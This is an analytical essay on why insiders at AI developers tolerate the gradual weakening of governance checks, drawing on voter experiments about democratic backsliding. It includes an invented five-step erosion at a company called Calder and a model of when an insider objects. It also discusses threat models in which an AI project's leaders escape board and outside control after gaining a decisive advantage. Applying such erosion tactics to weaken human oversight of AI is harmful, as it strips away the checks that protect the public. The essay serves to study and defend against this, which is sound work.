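# Why insiders tolerate incremental erosion of an AI project's checks

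## Checks, insiders and gradual erosion

The organisations that build the most capable AI systems have internal rules and bodies that limit what their leaders can do. A board can dismiss the chief executive, a safety committee can hold back a release, and a written threshold can require developers to stop. But leaders can weaken these limits gradually, through steps that are each lawful and plausibly justified. Political scientists have long studied why voters tolerate this from elected governments. Some writers on AI governance now ask why the staff and directors of AI developers tolerate it from their leaders.

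A check is any rule, body or practice inside an AI project that can stop or reverse a decision by its leaders. An insider is an employee, manager or director of the project who could help enforce a check. Incremental erosion is the weakening of checks through a series of steps, each small or lawful enough that the leaders can defend it on its own.

### The checks an AI project can have

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, the company that develops ChatGPT, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee with authority to halt a release that it finds unsafe. When Fortune (2025) described the committee, it had four members and was led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman,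 was a member (OpenAI, 2024). A few months later, Altman was no longer on the committee and it could delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees holding a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees have made up a majority of the board since the drug-company executive Vas Narasimhan joined it. Employees also have a small formal role. They vote if the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's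 corporate structure*, so outsiders had to guess the terms on which shareholders could dissolve the trust.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a longer list of checks for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Work would have to halt at certain thresholds of dangerous capability. At checkpoints, such as before training starts or before staff use a new model internally, the technical team would have to argue to the board that continuing is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. A dissent channel would have to settle disputes, whereas many existing channels only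 pass complaints upwards.

These checks have no effect until somebody uses them. For the emergency stop to work, a junior engineer has to decide that what she sees is dangerous and say so, and a designated colleague has to carry out the order. Somebody then writes a justification, perhaps within the hour, and a few hours later the board decides whether the stop should stand. If the engineer keeps quiet or the colleague stalls, training continues, even though the rule remains formally in place. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using dissent channels, although most agencies formally prohibit retaliation.

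OpenAI's committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified in court that it had formally requested a delay two times and met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring. The group doubts that part-time directors with no publicly known staff of their own would learn in time about things they should stop. Most of them also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Kolter does not vote on that board, and neither will Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher the OpenAI Foundation has since added to its own board and to the committee.

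### Aggrandizement and coups

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, gave gradual erosion in politics its usual name, executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power "one by one" through legal channels such as referendums and new laws, while remaining in office. In a coup, which is faster and illegal, soldiers or other members of the state elite try to oust the sitting leader. In an executive coup, or self-coup, an elected leader suspends the constitution outright and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s and one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Aggrandizement grew more common over the same period.

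Bermeo's main example is Turkey. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, after which the president could name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that supervises judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. For Bermeo, the defining feature of this kind of erosion is that each change is made by a vote or by an elected official's lawful decree, so the leader can present it as the people's will.

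The term here also covers the same conduct by the leaders of an AI project. Staff do not elect the chief executive, so the legal channel is instead a board resolution, a revised policy or a reorganisation within the leader's authority. The closest equivalent to a self-coup would be a chief executive who locks the directors out overnight.

A lockout would give opponents a specific event to rally against. Bermeo observed that slow erosion usually lacks such an event. Each measure looks too arcane to draw a crowd, and a bad purpose is hard to prove because healthy democracies revise the same kinds of law all the time. Some of the institutions under attack are not worth defending as they stand, so attacks on them can't serve as a simple alarm. The same is true in companies, where a safety committee really can be slow or badly run.

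Bermeo also found some comfort in gradual erosion, because the parts of the system that still stand can correct the rest. In Ecuador, for example, after mass protests and defeats in local elections, President Rafael Correa announced that he would not run again in 2017.

### When outsiders can no longer correct the project

Correction of that kind takes time and somebody strong enough to do it. An AI project might leave neither if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, company or state could stop it from getting its way. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, describes how this could happen. If the first AGI leads quickly to systems far beyond human ability, its owner might automate nearly all of the economy, raise an army or sabotage competing projects before anyone else could respond. Forethought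 calls this speculative and says its likelihood depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how concentrated control of it is.

Leaders who escape their own board's control ordinarily still face outside checks. Customers can leave, shareholders can revolt, a competitor's engineers can spot malpractice, and a court can issue an order. At some companies, shareholders are already a weak constraint. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing creates five classes of common stock and puts one on sale, and 凤凰网科技 adds that ordinary shareholders will have no say in most major decisions. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the Western efforts would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the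 motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project's checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Forethought also thinks that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

Forethought rates a private company as the least likely kind of project to end up beyond all control, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. So insiders at a private laboratory become the last check only if the government is slow, badly informed or on the leaders' side. A government's own project lacks this outside check, though other countries might still make threats.

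Insiders may lose their power to enforce checks. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that running Amazon or launching a coup has always required the cooperation of many people, and that AI workers could remove that need. If Hadshar is right, staff have the most power well before a project gains a decisive lead, when the danger is still hypothetical and each step looks minor.

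Designers can make refusal harder to bypass. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It would also split the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds agreed. This split protects against a single defector, but not against a majority of key-holders who no longer want to refuse.

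### Five steps at an invented company

Calder is an invented AI company with a few hundred employees and a board of seven. It starts with good checks, and over two years its chief executive proposes five changes.

| Step | Before | After | Reason the leaders give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The safety committee can veto a release | The committee advises and the chief executive decides | A veto cost six weeks over a fault that proved trivial |
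| 2 | The committee's reports go to the whole board and the research staff | The reports go only to the chief executive | Somebody leaked a report to the press |
| 3 | A model past a danger threshold stays unreleased until its safeguards pass a test | The chief executive can waive the threshold if a rival is about to release a similar model | Waiting hands the market to a less careful developer |
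| 4 | Any employee can take an objection to the committee and get a written answer | Objections go to a manager, then to a legal department that answers to the chief executive | Model secrets need tighter handling |
| 5 | A majority of the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | The chief executive has the final say on training, release and internal use, and dismissal takes a unanimous vote | Decisions now take hours, and the board meets monthly |

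A reasonable person could defend any row of this table, and some of the reasons may be true. But later steps also weaken the checks that earlier steps left in place. Step 1 replaces a veto with advice, and after step 2 the directors cannot tell whether the chief executive is following that advice. By step 3 few people can judge a waiver, because few see the test results. Step 4 removes the place to complain about this, and step 5 removes the power to act on a complaint. At the end, one person decides what Calder trains, releases and uses, and no likely vote can change that. Safety committees don't always lose power in this way. OpenAI's gained power in 2024, when it went from giving advice to having a power of delay.

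### Four kinds of tolerance

Suppose that nobody at Calder acts against step 2. That is tolerance, and it can come from at least four different states of mind.

Some insiders approve because they think the leak did real harm and that fewer people should see the reports. They may be right. If they are wrong, an argument about what the wide circulation was for might change their minds.

Other insiders recognize the erosion but tolerate it because of what they expect to lose by opposing it, including money, career prospects, relationships and the project's success. For example, a director may dislike that the board is losing its ability to see what the company is doing, but opposing the chief executive would put at risk her seat, a working relationship and perhaps the success of a project she believes in. More information will not persuade her to object, because she already understands the change,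 but she might object if she had less to lose.

Many insiders do not notice the erosion. They never read the reports, or they hear about a new distribution list and do not connect it with the loss of a veto. The remedy for them is information, such as a notice of every rule change that shows the current rules beside the founding ones.

Some insiders disapprove but say nothing. A researcher would go to a fair amount of trouble to get the reports back, but she believes that her colleagues don't mind losing them and that one objection would achieve nothing. She needs a way to find out what they think before she has to object on her own.

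These people look the same from outside, because in each case the change goes through and nobody resigns. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, draws a similar distinction in research on voters. One account holds that voters recognise a breach of democratic rules but accept it for the sake of party or policy, and the other that they do not recognise the breach. Clayton's own survey experiments support the second account, since Americans rated the steps that prepare a power grab as much less threatening than the power grab itself. Clayton also cites a formal model by Luo and Przeworski, in which a leader takes so many small steps that citizens can no longer remove him by the time they understand where the steps lead.

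The equivalent claim to test for AI projects is that insiders accept in steps what they would reject as a single proposal. For this to be true of Calder, its staff and directors would have to refuse the five changes if the chief executive proposed them all at once, but allow them over two years. If they would have accepted the whole package anyway, out of conviction or for the money, then dividing it into steps explains nothing. The steps also explain little if circumstances changed in between. If a rival really did pull ahead after step 2, for example, people would have an honest reason to think differently about step 3. Going slowly also helps opponents of the changes, because five proposals give insiders five chances to refuse, and most of the checks still work during the earlier ones.

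## What experiments show about voters and democratic rules

Most experiments on tolerance use voters, who hold a powerful check because they can remove a politician who breaks democratic rules. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, noted that more than 85% of Americans agree that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government. But people can agree with that without giving anything up. To test how much they would give up for democratic rules, Graham and Svolik had respondents choose between candidates who differed in party, policy and respect for those rules.

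### How a voter weighs a breach

Graham and Svolik start from a model of a single voter that extends Svolik's earlier work on polarisation. Nalepa (2020) summarises that earlier theory in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*: when candidates stand far apart, citizens who strongly prefer one may overlook that candidate's offences against democracy to keep the other out. Nalepa tests this theory on Poland against a rival explanation, the selective way Polish governments dealt with the legacy of the communist regime.

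In the model, voter i's payoff from candidate j is

uᵢⱼ = −Σₖ aₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² − d·Mⱼ

The index k runs over the issues in the election, such as taxes or immigration. On issue k, xᵢₖ is the voter's favourite policy, xⱼₖ is the candidate's platform, and aₖ is the weight the voter gives the issue. The formula squares the distance between xᵢₖ and xⱼₖ, so a platform twice as far from the voter's favourite policy counts four times as much against the candidate. Mⱼ measures how undemocratic the candidate's position is (M stands for manipulation). In the simplest case, it equals 1 for a candidate who breaks a democratic rule and 0 for one who does not. The weight the voter puts on fair competition is d.

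Every voter in this model dislikes a breach of democratic rules, whichever side commits it, so any tolerance of breaches must come from the other terms in the formula.

Suppose that the election turns on one issue and that candidate 1's platform, x₁, lies to the right of candidate 2's, x₂. Only candidate 1 breaks a rule. A voter whose favourite policy is x still votes for candidate 1 if

−a(x − x₁)² − d ≥ −a(x − x₂)²

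Moving the policy terms to one side gives a[(x − x₂)² − (x − x₁)²] ≥ d. The expression in square brackets equals 2(x₁ − x₂)(x − m), where m is the midpoint between the two platforms. Dividing both sides by 2a(x₁ − x₂) then gives

x ≥ m + d / [2a(x₁ − x₂)]

The swing voter is the one who exactly meets this condition. If neither candidate breaks a rule, her position is the midpoint. A breach by candidate 1 shifts the swing voter's position to the right by d / [2a(x₁ − x₂)]. People between the midpoint and this new position prefer candidate 1's policies but vote for candidate 2 because of the breach. People further to the right tolerate the breach.

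To illustrate the model, Graham and Svolik set a = 8 and d = 2 and put the platforms at 1/5 and −1/5. The platforms are 0.4 apart, so the shift is 2 / (2 × 8 × 0.4), or about 0.31. If the candidates move to 2/5 and −2/5, the distance doubles and the shift halves, to about 0.16.

When the platforms are closer, a voter at 0.25 loses only 0.02 from candidate 1's policy, but the breach adds 2, for a total loss of 2.02. Her loss under candidate 2 is 1.62, so she defects to candidate 2. Once the candidates have moved apart, her loss is 2.18 under candidate 1, including the breach, and 3.38 under candidate 2, so she stays with candidate 1. She cares about democracy as much as before, but her alternative has become worse. Raising a, the importance of the policy issue, works the same way.

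Real voters are less predictable than this, so Graham and Svolik add a random term to the payoff, which replaces the sharp cut-off with a probability. With the closer platforms, the chance that the voter at 0.25 picks candidate 1 falls from 83% to 40% after the breach. For a voter further to the right, at 0.5, it falls only from 96% to 77%. The breach reduces the payoff from candidate 1 by the same 2 units for both voters, but the second voter favored candidate 1 by a much larger margin before it.

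The model therefore predicts the most defection among voters who only narrowly prefer the offender. It predicts less defection when candidates are far apart, when voters cluster at the extremes, and when voters who are extreme on one issue are extreme in the same direction on the others.

### The candidate-choice experiment

In August and September 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans made 21,604 choices between invented candidates for a state legislature. Each respondent faced sixteen pairs. The researchers randomly assigned every candidate a party, an economic policy, a social policy and personal details such as age, race and profession.

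Each candidate also had a line about democracy. In four of the sixteen pairs, both candidates had a harmless one, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In seven pairs, one candidate had an undemocratic position instead. Some of these candidates supported closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party, or a redistricting plan that gave their own party extra seats despite a decline in the polls. Others said a governor from their party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or rule by executive order if opposing legislators would not cooperate. The remaining five pairs tested variations on this design.

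Graham and Svolik chose small breaches that a supporter could defend, because democracies now tend to erode through such breaches. They also left out loaded words like "gerrymandering". One to three weeks earlier, the same respondents had rated a list of practices, and the vast majority had correctly marked these as undemocratic. So ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain the results, although a practice is easier to recognise in a questionnaire about democracy than in a candidate's profile. Clayton's respondents may also have recognised the steps towards a power grab as breaches and still thought them minor.

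When neither candidate had an undemocratic position, each averaged 50% of the vote. A candidate with an undemocratic position got 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. But random assignment produces many contests that real voters rarely see, such as a Republican running to the left of a Democrat. Graham and Svolik removed these in stages, and the penalty shrank each time.

| Pairs of candidates included | Vote share lost after a breach (points) | 95% confidence interval |
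| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| One Democrat against one Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| As above, leaving out pairs with identical platforms | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| As above, with the Republican to the right on both issues | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The often-quoted 3.5-point figure is the least certain number in the table. With fewer pairs left to compare, its interval includes zero. The model predicts the downward trend, since each restriction makes the other candidate a worse substitute. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding*, one of the two researchers summed up the lesson: "people do care about democracy, but they also care about other things."

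A loss of 3.5 points changes the outcome only in a close race. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by about 6.9 points. Only 5.1% of US House districts had a closer result than that in 2016, and 15.2% did in 2018. In the other districts, a candidate from the dominant party could break one of these rules and still expect to win.

In contests between the parties, 63.1% of respondents backed their own party's candidate when both candidates had harmless records, and 54.8% did so when their own candidate had an undemocratic position. The position therefore lost the candidate 13.1% of those who would otherwise have voted for their party. Independents who leaned towards a party defected in large enough numbers to defeat its candidate. People who identified with the party split about evenly, and most strong partisans stayed with its candidate.

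Policy had a similar effect. If all voters had found the two candidates' platforms about equally attractive, an undemocratic candidate would have lost 12.9 points. If all had strongly favoured one platform, the loss would have been 3.0 points, with an interval that again includes zero. Graham and Svolik summarise this by saying that centrists punish breaches at four times the rate of extremists. "Centrist" here describes a person's position in a particular contest. Because the platforms were random, the same respondent could be a centrist in one pair and an extremist in the next. The figures therefore depend on what each choice put at stake for people, not only on how principled they are.

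### The double standard and the least punished breaches

The basic model gives a breach the same weight whoever commits it. To test this, Graham and Svolik added a discount that changes the weight from d to d(1 − p) when the candidate belongs to the voter's own party. If p is 0, the voter judges both sides alike, and if p is 1, only the other side's breaches count. They estimated p at 0.484, which means respondents judged the same breach about half as severely when their own side committed it. Democrats and Republicans did this to about the same extent. In the worked example, such a discount would cut the swing voter's shift from 0.31 to 0.16, the same reduction as doubling the distance between the platforms.

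Other researchers found the same habit when they asked about rules instead of candidates. *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat* (2022) reports that Americans were more supportive of policies that weaken democratic norms when a hypothetical scenario put their own party in power. The increase was larger among strong partisans and people who felt threatened by the other party.

Voters punished some breaches more than others. Candidates lost 16.1 points for wanting to prosecute journalists and 14.1 for saying that the governor should ignore court rulings. They lost 10.5 for saying that the governor should rule by executive order, and about the same for wanting to ban rallies. Rule by executive order is the item closest to executive aggrandizement, and it was among the breaches voters punished least. A conviction for underpaying taxes or a report of several extramarital affairs hurt a candidate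 more than any of the undemocratic positions.

Graham and Svolik also estimated that democracy had 18% of the weight in a respondent's choice, party 22%, economic policy 27% and social policy 33%. They describe most voters as "partisans first and democrats only second", but by these estimates policy counted for more than party. Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026), in *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?*, reanalysed 243 experiments with 434,079 respondents in 52 countries. In the American studies, they also found that partisans typically chose a candidate from the other party who shared their policy views over one from their own party who did not. Much of what looks like party loyalty may therefore be a preference for particular policies.

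### Montana, 2017

Choosing between invented candidates has no real consequences, so Graham and Svolik looked for a real election in which only some voters knew of an offence. They used Montana's special election of May 2017 for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. The evening before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a Guardian reporter who had repeatedly asked about health care. Montana's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements of Gianforte the next morning, but by then election officials had received 92.5% of the absentee ballots.

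Absentee voters may differ from election-day voters, so Graham and Svolik compared changes in the Republican vote share since November 2016 rather than the shares themselves. They studied 87 precincts in five counties where officials had counted the two kinds of ballot separately. In each precinct, they subtracted the change among absentee voters from the change among election-day voters. On average, the assault lowered Gianforte's share among election-day voters by 3.6 points. He won the election by 50.2% to 44.1%.

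In the researchers' fitted equation, the penalty was about 8 points in a precinct that had split evenly between the parties in 2016 and zero in one where Republicans had won about three quarters of the vote.

These were real votes, and they fit the claim that voters attached to a party punish its candidates less. The case is weaker evidence about gradual erosion, because an assault is sudden, plainly illegal and easy to condemn. It could also have turned voters against Gianforte even if they didn't care about press freedom.

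National elections are harder still to interpret, because voters can punish a government for many things with one vote. In the midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats won by more than 14 points. Enos (2026), in *Americans Rejected Authoritarianism, Democrats Should Govern Like It*, argues that voters were rejecting President Donald Trump's authoritarian conduct. Lee Drutman, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, instead attributes the result to the president's extreme unpopularity and the usual midterm swing against the party in power, in the Center for Ballot Freedom's *The Predictable Mistake Democrats Could Make After a Landslide* (2026). The two explanations overlap, since undemocratic conduct may have helped make the president unpopular. If Enos is right, a large electorate did punish such conduct, though only after it had become obvious.

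### Disapproval without a changed vote

Graham and Svolik's results could mean either that most people don't much mind a breach or that they mind a good deal but vote for the offender anyway. Surveys that ask about the rules directly favour the second reading. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) draws on weekly surveys from September 2022 to October 2023, with 45,095 respondents who passed an attention check. Only 8.4% agreed that their party should reduce the number of polling stations in areas that favour the other side, 12.2% were open to ignoring rulings by judges appointed by the other party's presidents, and 18.5% would let the government censor media that mostly attack their own party. Most people who accepted any of these breaches accepted just one, which suggests that few hold a general anti-democratic outlook.

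About 20% of Republican respondents put party loyalty above election rules and the Constitution when a Republican candidate disputes a result, but 66% of the House Republicans who voted on certifying the 2020 presidential election supported objections to it. The members who objected were not simply following local opinion, since their constituents were no more likely than other people to approve of such loyalty. Still, Holliday and colleagues point out that the same public keeps re-electing politicians who break democratic norms.

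Holliday and colleagues left one survey question out of their main analysis, which probably makes the public look more opposed to violations of democratic rules than it is. The question asked whether a president from the respondent's party should get around an uncooperative Congress by issuing executive orders. They considered this a more minor violation, but it is the question closest to executive aggrandizement. The low levels of support they report are for cruder breaches.

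*Citizens as a democratic safeguard* (Jacob 2024) reports an experiment in Poland that used an imaginary runoff between a candidate of the conservative Law and Justice party, then in government, and one from the liberal Civic Coalition. Participants chose a candidate and then learned who had won. If their candidate had won, they also learned whether the candidate had refused to appoint members of another party to the Electoral Commission. If their candidate had lost, they learned whether the candidate had conceded. The same participants then judged this behaviour and said whether they would support the candidate next time.

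Participants generally disapproved when their own candidate broke the rules, but their disapproval barely changed how they planned to vote. Better informed and more liberal participants were more critical, yet they too stayed with their candidate. Participants noticed the breach and tolerated it out of calculation. The order of events may have contributed, because participants had committed to a candidate before they heard about the breach, as voters usually have with a sitting politician.

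*Support and Opposition to Undemocratic Politicians* (Frederiksen, 2023) reports a more hopeful result from a survey of about 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea. Each person saw ten pairs of candidates for president or prime minister and rated their voting intentions on a five-point scale. A breach of democratic rules reduced support by about the same amount whatever people thought of the candidate's party. Where policy agreement or competence made any difference, it increased the penalty. Frederiksen had expected people to forgive a breach more readily if they liked the candidate's party, shared the candidate's policies or saw a candidate with a reputation for competence.

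But popular candidates started with more support, so a candidate from a well-liked party could lose some for a breach and still be ahead of a law-abiding candidate from a party the respondent detested.

Most of the apparent conflict between Graham and Svolik's findings and Frederiksen's comes from measuring voters' responses differently. In Graham and Svolik's formula, a breach lowers every voter's payoff by the same amount, d. Frederiksen's rating scale can register that loss even when a voter still prefers the same candidate, whereas a choice between two candidates registers it only if it is large enough to reverse her preference. Frederiksen suggests that the gloomier conclusions come mainly from comparing the effect of a breach with the effects of party and policy, which are often larger.

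Graham and Svolik estimated that people discount their own party's breaches by about half, whereas Frederiksen found that party made little difference to the penalty. Some of Frederiksen's candidates took cruder positions, such as calling it legitimate to fight political opponents in the streets, which may be harder for loyal supporters to excuse. The two studies also covered different countries and measured support differently, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

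If people tolerate breaches because they don't notice them, pointing them out should help. *Party over Democracy* describes a test in which American partisans read an explicit statement of how a politician from their own party had violated a democratic principle, for example by banning opponents' public gatherings. This lowered support for the politician only slightly in a representative sample. The study concludes that some Americans knowingly put party first, but *Rationalizing Democracy* argues that people usually approve of such behaviour because they don't see it as undemocratic.

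### Why a choice between two candidates can understate commitment

A respondent who must pick one of two candidates can punish her own side only by choosing the opponent. Real voters have milder options, such as staying at home, which costs the offender a vote without giving the opponent one and so changes the margin half as much as switching sides. When Graham and Svolik examined turnout separately, they found that respondents were more likely to abstain the more strongly they preferred a candidate with an undemocratic position. In their main results, such a respondent counts as a loyal supporter, although she might not vote in a real election.

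Primary elections give voters another way to punish a candidate without electing the other party. Candidates who breached democratic rules lost 13.3 points in contests against a member of their own party, compared with 10.4 in contests between parties. But the people most willing to punish an undemocratic Republican are Democrats, and most states do not allow them to vote in a Republican primary. The reverse is true of undemocratic Democrats. This double standard makes primaries a weaker check than they seem.

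The best evidence that the two-candidate format matters comes from experiments that Huang, Lovett and Helmke published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They varied both the candidates and the number of races on the ballot. When respondents could vote in only one race, a candidate who breached democratic rules lost 11%, close to Graham and Svolik's overall figure. When the ballot had several races, the loss rose to 17.9%. The increase held across different kinds of breach, platforms and combinations of offices, and data from the 2022 midterm elections were consistent with it.

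A Republican who objects to one Republican candidate can vote against that person and still support the party in the other races, which Huang and colleagues call "democratic balancing". Voters then give up less by defecting, so more of them do it, even though they don't value democracy more than before. An estimate from a single race therefore partly measures how much the experiment made voters give up to object.

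Adding options does not always have this effect. Frederiksen ran two further experiments with 2,100 respondents in England to test whether Labour and Conservative supporters would desert an undemocratic candidate more readily if they had a more moderate alternative. One experiment added a candidate from the centrist Liberal Democrats. The other always included the Liberal Democrat but varied whether the party had a real chance of winning the constituency. In both, total defection stayed about the same. People who would have deserted anyway moved to the Liberal Democrats instead of the main opponent.

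When only one seat is at stake, a supporter who votes for a third party can still make her own side lose that seat. On a longer ballot, she can oppose one candidate and still help her party win the other offices. This may explain why adding races increased punishment but adding a party did not.

Experiments can also overstate voters' commitment to democratic rules. *Who tolerates democratic backsliding* (2023) reports on an experiment in which 1,829 people in Hungary chose between two profiles of political leaders. The profiles gave the leaders' views on the courts, the economy and traditional culture, but not their parties. All groups of voters strongly rejected leaders with undemocratic views, and those views affected the choice more than anything else in the profile. The survey ended in January 2022, and that April Viktor Orbán, who had been weakening Hungary's checks since 2010, won a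 fourth consecutive term.

The researchers suggest that the gap exists partly because of electoral manipulation and partly because leaders rarely advocate such breaches openly. Leaving out party affiliation must also have removed one of the main reasons for sticking with an offender. Poorer respondents were still more open to a trade for direct payments, and religious respondents to one for cultural conservatism. A leader could therefore hold a majority together by offering each group something different in return for its tolerance.

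Profiles of this kind also state the breach plainly in a short list of the candidate's qualities. Frederiksen points out that real politicians justify what they do, and that their supporters may have a strong personal attachment to them. Experiments with unnamed candidates miss both. So the two-candidate format probably understates people's commitment to democratic rules, while the unnaturally clear presentation probably overstates their vigilance.

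Frederiksen also compared real governments over time, using data from 43 countries. Governments that behaved undemocratically lost a great deal of public support in young democracies, but not in old ones. One possible explanation was that people who have long lived under democracy stop believing it can fail. Frederiksen tested this by telling respondents in ten countries that democracy could break down. Many came to see it as more vulnerable, but they were hardly any more willing to punish an undemocratic candidate.

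## From voters to staff and directors

A voter can punish a politician in secret and without risking her job, but an employee or director who opposes the leaders of an AI project usually does so under her own name, in front of people who influence her work, pay and next position. Applying the voter model to insiders therefore requires an extra term for this personal risk.

### When an insider objects

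Suppose that the leaders propose a step that weakens a check. An insider objects when

q(dM − L) > c

M is again the size of the breach and d is the weight she gives it, so dM is the value she places on the part of the check that the step would remove. L is what the project loses if somebody stops the step, such as the six weeks Calder lost to a veto. q is how much her objection raises the chance of stopping the step, and c is what she loses personally by objecting, whether or not she succeeds. The inequality is an original illustration, not a published model, and the numbers below are hypothetical.

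Multiplying out the bracket gives qdM > c + qL. The right-hand side is the total expected loss from objecting, which is her personal loss (c) plus the project's expected loss (qL).

The four kinds of tolerance correspond to different variables. An insider who approves of a step thinks L is larger than dM. One who does not notice the erosion estimates that M is close to zero. One who calculates finds c or L too high, and a silent opponent believes q is negligible.

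### One large step or ten small ones

Suppose an insider with q = 0.2, d = 1 and c = 1 faces a proposal to remove several checks at once, with M = 10 and L = 2. Her expected gain from objecting is 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6. That is more than 1, so she objects.

If the leaders divide the proposal into ten equal steps, each has M = 1 and L = 0.2, so her expected gain from opposing any one of them is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Her personal cost is still 1, so she lets all ten pass, even though she would have opposed the same changes as a single proposal. Two equal steps would have been enough, since her expected gain from opposing either one would be only 0.8.

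She weighs every step correctly and doesn't grow used to the earlier ones. The result arises entirely because annoying the chief executive over a small matter hurts her as much as annoying him over a large one. If she opposed all ten steps, she would lose 10 and gain an expected total of 1.6.

If the cost shrinks in proportion to the step, the effect disappears. Opposing one of the ten steps then costs 0.1, and she objects to each of them. Real costs probably lie in between, and even a small fixed part can matter. If 0.1 of the original cost is fixed and the other 0.9 shrinks with the step, opposing one of ten steps costs 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and she stays silent.

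| Proposal | Expected gain from objecting | Personal cost | Does she object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large step | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
| One of ten steps, cost entirely fixed | 0.16 | 1 | No |
| One of ten steps, cost in proportion to the step | 0.16 | 0.1 | Yes |
| One of ten steps, a tenth of the cost fixed | 0.16 | 0.19 | No |

If an insider foresees the whole series and expects that defeating the first step will end it, they weigh 1.6 against 1 and object immediately.

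Voters also face a fixed loss, because deserting a candidate over even a small breach means giving up the whole programme. An insider can oppose one rule change and still keep the chief executive and his strategy. The project can therefore lose less from her opposition when the change is smaller, and the loss that stays fixed is mainly personal to her.

Real steps are rarely equal. At Calder, the fifth step took away the board's power to dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, which an insider might value far more than a distribution list. She might be willing to object then, but the earlier steps have already lowered q, because the directors no longer see the reports that would support her. If q has fallen to 0.1, opposing even the original undivided proposal is worth only 0.8 to her.

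### What staff have instead of a vote

Unlike voters, staff have no guarantee that their objections will be counted, and they have no secret ballot. If a researcher refuses to work on a release, her manager knows the same day. Participants in Graham and Svolik's experiment risked nothing by abandoning a candidate, so their defection rates are weak evidence of what people do when c is high.

But q can be much larger for an employee than for a voter. One vote almost never decides a national election, while a safety team may have a dozen members, two of whom understand a particular test. These employees also learn about a problem long before outsiders do. The company can't quickly replace somebody who knows how its training system works, and if she leaves for a competitor, she takes some of her knowledge with her.

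Much of this leverage comes from work that staff could withhold, and AI is taking over a growing share of that work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (June 2026) described an internal test of research judgement, in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research sessions with a human researcher's choice. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. According to the evaluation organisation METR, the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven.

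If researchers refuse to prepare a model for release and AI agents can do the job, the refusal does the project little harm. Without dismissing anyone, the leaders can give the sensitive work to a small group with many agents, so that fewer people know enough to object or to tell an outsider. In the worked example, the insider stops opposing even the undivided proposal once q falls to 0.125. Her values and what she would lose by objecting are the same, but her objection is now less likely to change anything.

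Staff have not lost their leverage yet. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report attributed a "large majority" of merged code to Claude and described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. If AI writes most of the code but research is not yet twice as fast, the pace probably still depends on people doing the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments and judging the results. For a while, the few who do this may become harder to replace, because each supervises more output. Other staff would then lose leverage first.

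### Directors and the information they get

At many companies, a majority of directors can vote to dismiss the chief executive. But directors meet only occasionally, and much of what they know about the company comes from him. Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* analyses this problem. If the chief executive shares information, the board can advise him better but can also monitor him more closely. An independent board monitors more closely, so he has more reason to withhold information from it. Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that is friendly to management.

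Directors can also gather information themselves, for example by reading binders of business data before a meeting. In the *Biased Boards* (2024) model, an aggressive board has a strong incentive to do this, while a friendly one communicates better with the chief executive.

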